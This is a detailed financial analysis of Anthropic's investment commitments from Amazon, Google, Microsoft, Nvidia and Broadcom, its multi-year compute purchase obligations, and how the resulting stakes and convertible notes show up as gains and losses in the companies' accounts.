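Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, disclosed more in its quarterly report for the three months to June, though it did not name Anthropic. It reported $20.0 billion of future funding for "a private company", payable in several parts through 2030. The money can take the form of loans or shares. Alphabet had no such commitment at the end of 2025, and the size and timing fit Anthropic closely.

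Alphabet called the milestones "operational and financial", so they may not depend on revenue alone. An operational milestone could be, for example, a certain number of Google's TPU chips in use. Part of Google's money would then depend on deliveries too, and its commitment would differ less from Amazon's.

Anthropic chooses whether to draw on Amazon's facility. Google, by contrast, may be entitled to invest as well as obliged to, since Alphabet wrote that its agreement includes "rights to participate in future capital funding" once Anthropic reaches the milestones.

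### How much of Google's money is left

Google's conditional commitment fell from $30 billion in April to $20.0 billion by the end of June, most likely because Google had already paid the difference. The total cost of Alphabet's main group of private company shares rose by $19.2 billion in the first half of 2026, which is close to two payments of $10 billion. If Google had paid Anthropic only once by then, Alphabet must have spent at least $9 billion on other private companies. These figures make it more likely that Google supplied the $10 billion in Series H whose source is unnamed.

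Google may have paid so soon because Anthropic met a first revenue target. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from just over $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in late May. Alternatively, Google may have had a right to buy early, as Amazon did.

EconoTimes found in the S-1 that Google had a March 2026 option to buy up to $10 billion of nonvoting shares at the listing. Google used it to buy about $10 billion of shares, which reduced its conditional funding. If the reduction was dollar for dollar, about $10 billion of conditional funding remains.

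The table assumes that Google paid the standard price for each series, adjusted for Anthropic's later share split.

| When | What Google bought | Amount | Shares | Conditional money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Stock at the $350 billion valuation | $10 billion | 386 million | $30 billion |
| By 30 June 2026 | Probably Series H stock | $10 billion | 170 million | $20 billion |
| November 2026 | Class N stock at $83 a share | About $10 billion | 120 million | About $10 billion |

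Google's November purchase gave Anthropic cash that no longer depended on a revenue target. Google paid the same price as the public. The shares traded at about $95 on the first afternoon, so the stock Google had bought for $10 billion was then worth roughly $11.4 billion.

The 15% cap on Google's ownership that Fortune reported should allow the last $10 billion investment. At $83 a share, it would raise Google's stake from 13.4% to about 14.2%. If the share price fell by more than half, the same investment would take Google over the cap, unless the cap ended with the listing or Google lent the money instead of buying shares.

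### What Google will pay for the rest

The price of Google's later investments is not public, but Alphabet's accounts rule out the most generous terms, which would have let Google keep buying at the April price.

If Alphabet could buy at about $26 a share, the $20 billion remaining at the end of June would have bought about 772 million shares. Those shares were worth $45 billion at the Series H price, a gain of about $25 billion. Alphabet values the agreement by weighting possible outcomes by their probability. Even with a one in ten chance of Anthropic reaching the milestones, the right to buy at that price would have been an asset worth about $2.5 billion.

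Alphabet instead recorded a liability of $457 million, about 2% of the sum promised, because it expected to give slightly more than it would get back. That is consistent with a price close to the market value at the time of each payment, or with a loan on ordinary terms. Google probably got a bargain only on the first $10 billion.

### Deliveries or revenue: who bears the risk

Anthropic's suppliers could deliver capacity late, or its customers could buy less than it expects. The table shows what would happen to the later money from Amazon and Google in each case, assuming that Google's remaining milestones are all about revenue.

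| Capacity | Sales | Amazon's later money | Google's later money |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Strong | Available | Available |
| Late | Strong | Delayed, and some may lapse | Available |
| On time | Weak | Available | Not available |
| Late | Weak | Delayed, and some may lapse | Not available |

Anthropic bears the risk of delay in Amazon's deal. If Amazon builds slowly, Anthropic has less capacity and less money to rent more elsewhere. In Google's deal, a delay does not directly stop the money, but it could indirectly, because Anthropic needs chips to serve customers and earn the revenue.

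Anthropic could get around that by renting other machines at short notice, as it did at great cost in the third quarter of 2026. The resulting sales would count in full toward a revenue target, however little profit they made, so Anthropic has some reason to keep selling at a loss when it is close to a target.

If Anthropic's sales were weak, Amazon would still have to provide its money, in return for shares in a company with worse prospects, while Google could keep its money. The size of Amazon's loss would depend on the share price set in the contract, which Anthropic withheld.

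Suppose, hypothetically, that Google paid its last $10 billion in two halves, one when Anthropic's annual revenue reached $100 billion and the other at $150 billion. If revenue stalled at $90 billion, Google would pay none of that money, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for capacity it had ordered in expectation of growth. If Amazon's data centres opened on time, Anthropic could draw the full $15 billion left in Amazon's funding facility.

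Amazon's promise therefore protects Anthropic better if business is bad. Google's money arrives when business is good, and a company with fast-growing sales can usually raise money from other investors too. Google's money could still help, because in March 2026 Anthropic could not have known that it would sell more than $90 billion of shares to the public in November. Fast growth also uses up cash, since a company has to pay for some of its new capacity before customers use it.

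Google sells Claude through Google Cloud, so it has some influence over whether Anthropic meets a revenue target. According to EconoTimes, sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The 48% includes sales through Amazon's and Microsoft's marketplaces, so Google's share is smaller.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The announcement included no delivery or revenue conditions for either investment.

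"Up to" may mean that the investor will pay the full amount in stages, or that it will decide later how much to invest. Without access to the contracts, it would be wrong to assume Anthropic could demand the $15 billion.

Some of the money from Microsoft and Nvidia arrived with Series G in February 2026, as AllMind notes, but Anthropic gave no amount for either company. The $15 billion from cloud providers in Series H probably included none of Microsoft's money, because Amazon's $5 billion and Google's likely $10 billion add up to the full amount. Nvidia could have invested in Series H outside the $15 billion.

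Microsoft and Nvidia both bought Class N shares at the listing. Google took about $10 billion of the $26 billion placement, which left about $16 billion for Microsoft, Nvidia and the four other buyers. Google's purchase reduced its commitment. Microsoft's and Nvidia's purchases may likewise have used up what remained of their 2025 promises, or they may have been in addition to them.

The difference matters because the price rose so quickly. Here is what each $1 billion bought at the three prices, adjusted for the share split:

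| When | Price per share | Shares for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | 38.6 million |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | 17.0 million |
| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | 12.0 million |

Any money that Microsoft and Nvidia held back in February and invested at the listing bought less than a third as many shares as it would have then. The delay benefited Anthropic's other shareholders because the company raised the same sum while issuing far fewer shares.

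### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and supplies the finished systems. Anthropic will lease TPU capacity for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report from 1 October 2026. The capacity will start to arrive in 2027. Broadcom agreed to finance about a third of that cost with convertible notes.

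The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. Rijo's account of the contract shows how the notes work:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter.
2. Anthropic issues a note to Broadcom to cover some or all of the fee.
3. The note settles that part of the fee, and no cash changes hands.
4. Broadcom adds interest to the debt every quarter.

The contract does not allow Anthropic to take any of Broadcom's money as cash, Rijo reports. Anthropic can use Broadcom's notes only to pay Broadcom, whereas it could spend Amazon's or Google's money on salaries or on chips from a competitor. Of the five commitments, Broadcom's ties funding to supply most directly.

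Late delivery does less harm here than under Amazon's facility. If the equipment hasn't arrived, Anthropic presumably owes no rent on it and doesn't need to borrow. It would still be short of chips, but it would not lose cash it was counting on for other bills.

The main financial risk falls on Broadcom, which would hand over equipment in exchange for notes promising later payment from the company using it. Broadcom has some protection. KSL reports that Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. Broadcom can also bring in a financing partner. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, which would let the holder gain if Anthropic did well.

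Anthropic has less protection if it gets into trouble. Some defaults would make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its ability to cover them with the notes. Slow sales alone would not have this effect, though they might with Google's money. But if slow sales led Anthropic to miss a payment, it could lose the financing just when more of its lease payments came due.

### One year's interest

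The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year. Suppose Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent with a note and repays nothing for a year. If Broadcom charges a quarter of the annual rate each quarter, the debt grows like this:

| Quarter | Debt at the start | Interest added | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000.0 million | $22.5 million | $1,022.5 million |
| 2 | $1,022.5 million | $23.0 million | $1,045.5 million |
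| 3 | $1,045.5 million | $23.5 million | $1,069.0 million |
| 4 | $1,069.0 million | $24.1 million | $1,093.1 million |

The interest comes to $93.1 million. It would be $90 million if Broadcom charged interest only on the original sum. The extra $3.1 million is interest charged on earlier interest, and it grows with time. After five years, the total debt would be about $1.56 billion.

The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". At that rate, one year's interest on the same $1 billion would be $136.5 million.

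Alphabet, a much safer borrower than Anthropic, borrowed $20.0 billion in early 2026 at an average rate of 4.80%. Anthropic would be expected to pay more than that, but lenders usually accept less interest on debt they can convert into shares, and Broadcom gets both 9% interest and the option to convert. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion and owed it for a year, the interest would be about $3.9 billion.

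Anthropic had good reason to accept these terms in March 2026, when it was taking on a very large lease and did not know how much money it could raise. If the rent is spread evenly, $42 billion would cover the first 20 months. Customers could start paying for the new capacity before Anthropic had to pay cash for it.

By December the notes looked expensive. Anthropic has since raised enough money to pay the early rent in cash, which would save it 9% a year. Like Amazon's facility, the notes now look most useful as a reserve in case investors become less willing to buy shares.

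Anthropic has probably not issued any notes to Broadcom so far. It said it expected to sell none to Broadcom before the listing, and Amazon held all the notes outstanding at the end of September. The only known cash payment under the agreement is Anthropic's own deposit.

Broadcom is also supporting a separate loan for its chips. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the four financial firms' plan to lend to a company created for this deal, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the equipment's future value, up to the amount of the loans with first claim on the equipment.

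In that deal, outside lenders supply the cash, so Broadcom can collect payment for its chips upfront. But Broadcom keeps much of the risk that the chips will lose value faster than expected. The $63 billion is not a promise to invest in Anthropic, so it does not belong in a comparison of the five commitments.

### The five commitments compared

The five promises add up to as much as $122 billion, but that total combines money already invested, money that depends on conditions, and rent that Anthropic can postpone. Amazon and Google have paid about $40 billion of it and will provide about $25 billion more if Anthropic and its suppliers meet the conditions. Whatever remains of Microsoft's and Nvidia's promises is also outstanding.

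The last column covers only payments under these commitments. It excludes Amazon's and Google's earlier investments and the shares that Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought at the listing.

| Company | Amount | Trigger | Instrument | Price | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $25 billion | $5 billion at once, the rest as Amazon delivers capacity; an option allowed $5 billion early | Nonvoting preferred stock, then common stock | $25.91 and $58.90 a share so far; later price withheld | $10 billion |
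| Google | Up to $40 billion | $10 billion at once, the rest on operational and financial milestones, including revenue; an option allowed $10 billion at the listing | Shares, with loans possible later | $350 billion valuation at first, $83 a share at the listing; later price not public | About $30 billion |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | None announced | Preferred stock for the Series G part | $25.91 a share for that part, if at the round's price | An undisclosed part |
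| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | None announced | Preferred stock for the Series G part | $25.91 a share for that part, if at the round's price | An undisclosed part |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Chip rent falling due | Convertible notes, never cash | 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued in a Breach Period | Probably nothing |

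## What computing capacity must Anthropic buy, and how much has arrived?

Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion by April 2036 for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use all of it. Most of that capacity had not arrived by December 2026.

### The three minimums

The first amendment to Anthropic's S-1, filed on 2 November 2026, gives a minimum for each company. Sean worked out the yearly averages by spreading each sum evenly over its contract:

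| Supplier | Signed | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

These minimums can rise. The first public version of the S-1, a week earlier, had listed Google's minimum as $114.5 billion, as Rijo noted. Anthropic and Google kept amending their March contract through October.

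According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the S-1 requires the minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if Amazon delivers everything on time but demand for Claude falls and Anthropic spends only $80 billion on AWS by April 2036, Anthropic would owe Amazon up to another $30 billion for capacity it never used.

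Anthropic starts paying for capacity only when the supplier delivers it, so the cloud providers bear much of the risk that they build too slowly. Anthropic bears the risk that demand falls, and it can't pass that risk on to its own customers because they can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

### When Anthropic can end the contracts

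Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously fails to do what the contract requires (a material breach) and doesn't fix the failure. A fall in sales or a cheaper offer from another supplier is not grounds for ending a contract.

The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel particular blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This may already matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. It is not clear whether any of those chips were meant for Anthropic. Even if they were, a company short of capacity would probably rather wait than cancel.

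Anthropic has no such right against Amazon or Google. It could end its contract with either company over a late data centre only if the delay was bad enough to count as a material breach.

### Why the press reported larger figures

In April, Anthropic said it was committing "more than $100 billion over the next ten years" to AWS. The S-1 lists the minimum for that contract as $110.0 billion.

The figures for Google are harder to reconcile. In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) repeated a report that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years for cloud computing and chips. That averages $40 billion a year, more than twice the average in the S-1.

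The larger figure may include capacity outside the March contract. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Google is one of several providers, and if its share were about $80 billion, its total would be about $200 billion. This explanation holds only if Anthropic had already agreed to buy the extra capacity by May. Zinner concluded only that the S-1 does not show whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

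The totals for all suppliers vary even more:

| Total | Source | What it counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, September 2026 | Deals signed since October 2025, for 14.8 GW | Press tally |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, October 2026 | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus the extra TPU capacity | Commitments plus an estimate |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October 2026 | Commitments in the first public S-1 | Approximate total |
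| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire, November 2026 | Signed contracts for AI computing | Minimums and ceilings mixed |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | Purchase commitments and leases | Company total |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November 2026 | The same, updated | Company total |

The lowest and oldest total comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. It appeared about seven weeks before the S-1 became public, so it could not draw on the contract terms in the filing. A Russian summary, ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), cites an anonymous source as saying that Anthropic had reserved another one to two gigawatts before October 2025.

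*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its total as a range only because Anthropic gave a range for the extra TPU capacity. It dates the other $417 billion to 31 December 2025, before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon. Either that date is wrong, or the total leaves out the two largest minimum commitments.

Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion using the October version of the S-1, about $95 billion less than the figure Anthropic published a few days later. Deals signed in October and the higher minimum for Google may explain some of the gap.

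AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) is the most useful of the press counts because it also sorts the contracts by how easily Anthropic could leave them. It classes $441.7 billion as non-cancellable, including the three cloud minimums, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. However, it counts every contract at face value, so it includes the full amount of any "up to" deal.

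Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is the best one to use, since it is the most recent and comes from the company that has to pay. It is larger than the press counts partly because it includes leases. Anthropic rents most of its infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

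The $900.9 billion total excludes the extra TPU capacity, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments because the cost depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it and the price. Adding the estimated cost would bring the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

The payments also come much earlier than an even spread over two decades would suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the 10 November amendment, from which the yearly averages follow:

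| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Half of the total is therefore due by the end of 2030. The years with the largest payments start in late 2027, and whether Anthropic can afford them depends on how fast its revenue grows.

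### Amazon's five gigawatts

Anthropic gets access to up to 5 GW of new capacity for its $110.0 billion. The contract covers Amazon's Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 AI chips, and Anthropic can choose to buy later generations when they come out. It also includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Some of the capacity will be in Asia and Europe, where Anthropic's customer base is growing.

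In April, Anthropic expected to receive "meaningful compute" within three months, as part of the nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026. It badly needed this capacity because growing demand had made Claude less reliable at busy times.

The 5 GW is a maximum, and Anthropic would probably pay Amazon well above the $110.0 billion minimum if it took all of it. The Information's count works out at about $35 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the minimum would buy about 3.1 GW. The comparison is rough because the contracts run for different lengths of time and Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than others.

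Amazon's obligations on chip performance matter because Anthropic has committed to the chips years in advance. If a future generation of chips ran Claude more slowly than planned, Anthropic would need more chips to do the same work. A large enough shortfall might count as a material breach and let Anthropic leave the agreement, but that depends on terms the companies have not published.

*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 does more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark for running AI models. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to companies outside AWS in 2027. Anthropic has a contract for its capacity, but it may have to compete with those buyers for more.

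Less is publicly known about Trainium4. Amazon had not disclosed all the chip's details by early December 2026, when Xie and colleagues published some of them. Anthropic has therefore committed to a chip that outsiders can't yet compare with the alternatives.

### Google's TPU capacity

The 5 GW from Google and Broadcom will use the next generation of TPUs, and deliveries start in 2027. In the Series H announcement, Anthropic described Amazon's capacity as "up to" 5 GW but Google's and Broadcom's as 5 GW. That may mean the Google and Broadcom figure is firmer, although a press release is weak evidence of a contract's terms.

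Anthropic will pay for TPUs in at least two ways. It rents capacity from Google's cloud under the contract with the $121.3 billion minimum, and it leases equipment from Broadcom. The further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 would be in addition to both.

### How much had arrived by December 2026?

The clearest company figure for Amazon's deliveries is from April 2026, when Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. Anthropic and Amazon had also launched Project Rainier, which Anthropic described as one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Both predate the new contract, so they do not show how much of the 5 GW Amazon has delivered since. In early December, the deadline for nearly 1 GW was still a few weeks away.

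Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how far the multi-year contracts had got:

1. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.
2. Of this, $5.0 billion went on capacity under short-term commitments.
3. That left at most $4.9 billion for all its multi-year contracts.
4. The Google and Amazon minimums average $6.9 billion a quarter between them.

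Even if all of the $4.9 billion went to Google and Amazon, Anthropic was spending with them at about 70% of the average rate it has promised. Its spending will have to rise in later years, which fits with most of the capacity arriving then.

The calculation could be off if some of the short-term capacity also came from Google or Amazon, or because costs in a company's accounts don't always match its payments in the same quarter. But the payments due over the next year support the same conclusion. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes by the end of September 2027 is about 1.8 times what it would spend in a year at the third quarter's pace. Since it generally pays the cloud providers on delivery, it must expect a lot more capacity soon.

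The new Amazon capacity was not enough to meet Anthropic's needs in the third quarter. Anthropic had expected a meaningful amount of it by July, yet still rented $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity that quarter. Amazon may have delivered late, or demand may have grown faster than Anthropic had planned for.

Anthropic had about 15 GW under contract in October, but an outside estimate suggests that much of it had no known location. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) matches between 5.9 and 9.6 GW to specific data centres, which it projects will be running in 2028. The companies may have chosen sites for the other 5.4 to 9.1 GW without announcing them. But a data centre that still needed land and a power supply in late 2026 would be unlikely to open soon.

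Zinner reports that Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it delivers computing capacity. The capacity required for each step is secret, so it is unclear from these figures whether Amazon has released the first $5 billion.

### SpaceX and the other suppliers

SpaceX is Anthropic's largest alternative to the three cloud providers. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that also develops AI models, for up to $120.5 billion of capacity using Nvidia chips. The deals run into 2029 and include access to SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres.

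Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to finish delivering its capacity in December 2026, and will then pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is slightly more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. SpaceXAI's capacity arrived within months, while much of what Anthropic has ordered from Amazon and Google is still years away.

SpaceXAI probably also supplied much of the third quarter's short-term capacity. Its deals began at the right time, are large enough, and commit Anthropic for only a few months.

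That short commitment makes the deals flexible but insecure. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either company can end the relevant agreement with 90 days' notice. If both agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI no more than about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, compared with the $120.5 billion ceiling.

Anthropic could use this right to save money once cheaper capacity arrives from Amazon and Google. SpaceXAI could also use it to take the machines back for its own models, and Anthropic could lose all of them by the end of June 2027. SpaceX would then lose a lot of income, since Cape Fear Advisors puts the yearly value of the deals at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. But SpaceX competes with Anthropic and might decide that the chips are worth more to it than the rent.

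The other suppliers are smaller or less certain:

- AMD agreed in July to supply up to 2 GW of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).
- Akamai, better known for delivering web content, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years.
- Nscale and CoreWeave, which specialise in renting out AI chips, also supply Anthropic. The yearly value of Nscale's deal is about 23 times its revenue, so it has to grow enormously before it can deliver.

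Having so many suppliers helps only if Claude can run on all their chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that divides its work between Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. If one supplier is late, Anthropic can move some of the work elsewhere, provided it can find spare machines.

Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three cloud providers make up 31% of its $900.9 billion in total commitments. That figure understates how much it still depends on them, because it may buy far more than it has promised to. Their share looks much higher in gigawatts. Amazon's 5 GW and the 5 GW from Google and Broadcom add up to two thirds of the 14.8 GW that The Information counted, if it included both in full. This share may overstate the dependence, since Broadcom supplies part of the TPU capacity and Amazon's figure is a ceiling.

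Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud providers' data centres. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. Anthropic expects this to make up a growing share of its computing investment. It has also bought commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators, at a cost of $3.4 billion, according to Better Data Center Project.

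But Anthropic will still depend on Google's technology in its own data centres. Forlini counts the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease, which covers equipment that uses Google's TPUs, as part of Anthropic Direct. Including that lease, the Google cloud contract and the extra capacity for 2028 to 2031, Anthropic expects to spend between $372 billion and $397 billion on capacity based mostly or entirely on Google's chips. That is more than a third of its planned purchases and over three times its minimum with Amazon.

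## How do the stakes appear in the companies' accounts?

Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026), Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge. Both figures came mostly from the higher price investors were paying for Anthropic's shares, and neither came from a payment between the two companies.

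Amazon paid $5 billion in cash for its Series H shares. The purchase created neither a profit nor a loss, because Amazon received stock worth the same amount. The profit and the loss came from stock and notes that Amazon already held.

### How one share price creates a profit and a loss

Suppose an investor lends a startup $100 million through a note that converts into 10 million shares. The shares are worth $10 each at the time. Ignoring interest, the accounts change like this as the price rises:

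| Event | Share price | Investor's accounts | Startup's accounts | Cash between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $10 | Note worth $100 million | Debt of $100 million | $100 million to the startup |
| New funding round | $25 | Note worth $250 million; gain of $150 million outside profit | Debt of $250 million; loss of $150 million | None |
| Conversion | $25 | Stock worth $250 million; the $150 million gain enters profit | No debt; equity up by $250 million | None |
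| Another round | $40 | Stock worth $400 million; another $150 million of profit | No change | None |

The startup reports a loss at the new round because it records the note at its current value, and the investor can now claim $250 million of shares. A company's success can therefore cause it to report a huge loss. The startup will never pay the $250 million in cash, but its other shareholders bear the cost because the investor gets shares for much less than anyone else would pay.

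The investor records its gain on the note in other comprehensive income, which companies report separately from profit. When the note converts into shares, the gain moves into profit, although the conversion itself doesn't make the investor richer. The startup then records no more losses from revaluing the note, because companies do not revalue their own shares.

Amazon's actual notes have gained far more than the one in the example. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), they convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them. The Series H price was $58.90 a share.

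### Amazon's gains

Amazon revalues its Anthropic preferred stock when a transaction, such as a funding round, provides a new price, and records the gain in profit. It estimates the value of its convertible notes every quarter but keeps the change out of profit until they convert.

In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon made a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, which was 42% of its pre-tax profit. Amazon told Fortune that the gain came from the Series G round and the conversion of some notes. The new price added $12.3 billion to the value of the preferred stock, and the conversion moved $4.5 billion of gains into profit. The converted notes had cost Amazon about $0.4 billion.

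Series H had a much larger effect. Amazon's net income rose to $62.6 billion in the second quarter, from $18.2 billion a year earlier, and its other income was nearly twice its operating income. About $50.5 billion of that other income probably came from Anthropic's preferred stock. Amazon valued the stock at $32.0 billion at the end of March, bought another $10.0 billion of it, and valued the total at $92.5 billion at the end of September. Almost none of the gain came in the third quarter. Lichtenberg reports $62.9 billion of gains on private investments over the nine months, and subtracting the first quarter's $12.3 billion leaves a similar figure of $50.6 billion.

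Most of the $65 billion in Series H came from investors that do not sell cloud capacity. Amazon supplied only $5 billion, so it did not set the price of its own holding alone.

Anthropic held no funding round in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $39 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon's net income fell slightly from a year earlier, to $20.7 billion, though its operating income rose about 60%. In its October results, Amazon (2026) attributed the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic that had raised net income in the third quarter of 2025.

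The notes followed a very different path:

| End of | Amazon's value for the notes | Amazon's value for the preferred stock |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion |
| March 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion |
| June 2026 | $97.9 billion | About $92.5 billion |
| September 2026 | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion |

The notes gained $48.3 billion in the third quarter, none of which was included in Amazon's profit. Since March they had gained $104 billion, about twice the profit Amazon reported on the preferred stock over the same period. The June value for the notes comes from *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊* (董, 2026), a Chinese article based on a Yahoo Finance report. The June value for the preferred stock is the September value minus the $39 million adjustment.

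Amazon also tends to raise its estimates for the notes ahead of funding rounds. Series G added $12.3 billion to the value of the preferred stock in the first quarter, but the notes gained only about $1.2 billion, probably because Amazon had already allowed for the round in December. By the end of September, Amazon valued the notes at about $79.44 for each share they could convert into and the preferred stock at about $56.40 a share. At the higher figure, its preferred stock would have been worth about $38 billion more.

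Amazon could report another very large gain for the fourth quarter, because the listing converted its preferred stock and some of its notes into ordinary shares. At the $83 offering price, the gain would add about $67 billion to profit, $44 billion from the preferred stock and $23 billion from the notes. The actual figure will depend on the share price at the end of December and on how Amazon values non-voting shares. If it uses the market price, each $1 change in the share price will change pre-tax profit by about $1.9 billion.

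### Alphabet's gains

Lichtenberg puts Alphabet's unrealised gain on its private stake at $117 billion. Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors found only that Alphabet's gains came "largely from a private company".

Anthropic probably accounts for much less than the full $117 billion. Before the listing, Google held about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $97 billion at the Series H price. Google had paid about $23 billion for them, so its gain was around $74 billion.

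The size of Alphabet's portfolio supports this lower estimate. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Alphabet's private holdings equal about 31% of its yearly revenue, or roughly $125 billion. If all of the $117 billion gain had come from Anthropic, that stake alone would have been worth about $140 billion. The larger figure may include companies that have since listed their shares.

Google probably recorded more of its gain in profit than Amazon did. Amazon owned every Anthropic note outstanding at the end of September, so Google's stake was in shares by then.

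### Anthropic's loss

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported this revenue alongside an $80.7 billion loss. A single line in the accounts, for changes in the value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs, made up 90% of the loss, so the two figures do not mean that Anthropic spent about six times what it earned. Derivative liabilities are obligations whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares later.

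Anthropic's operating result is a much better guide to its business. Rijo reported that Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, but without the non-cash charges for donations, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The charge for the notes reached $94.3 billion by the end of September, which Anthropic attributed to "increases in our enterprise valuation". At that date, it recorded the notes as a $130.5 billion liability, although Amazon had lent only $6.2 billion. If Anthropic's shares became almost worthless, Amazon's claim would be for roughly the amount it had lent.

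The notes convert into about 10% of all the shares that exist or that Anthropic may have to issue, so converting them would dilute the company's other shareholders.

These charges will continue because Amazon still holds notes that convert into 1.55 billion shares. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If they ended the year at that price, the remaining notes would add about $40 billion to Anthropic's loss for the fourth quarter. If the price fell far enough, Anthropic would report a gain on the notes.

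### Why do the companies value the same notes differently?

On 30 September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noticed the $15.7 billion gap by comparing the two companies' filings. Some difference is normal because a borrower's valuation of its debt reflects the risk that the borrower will not pay, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap this large.

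The risk of non-payment can explain only a small part of the gap. That risk mainly affects the $6.2 billion of principal, while almost all of the notes' value comes from the right to receive shares. Even if Anthropic had valued the principal at zero, more than half of the gap would remain.

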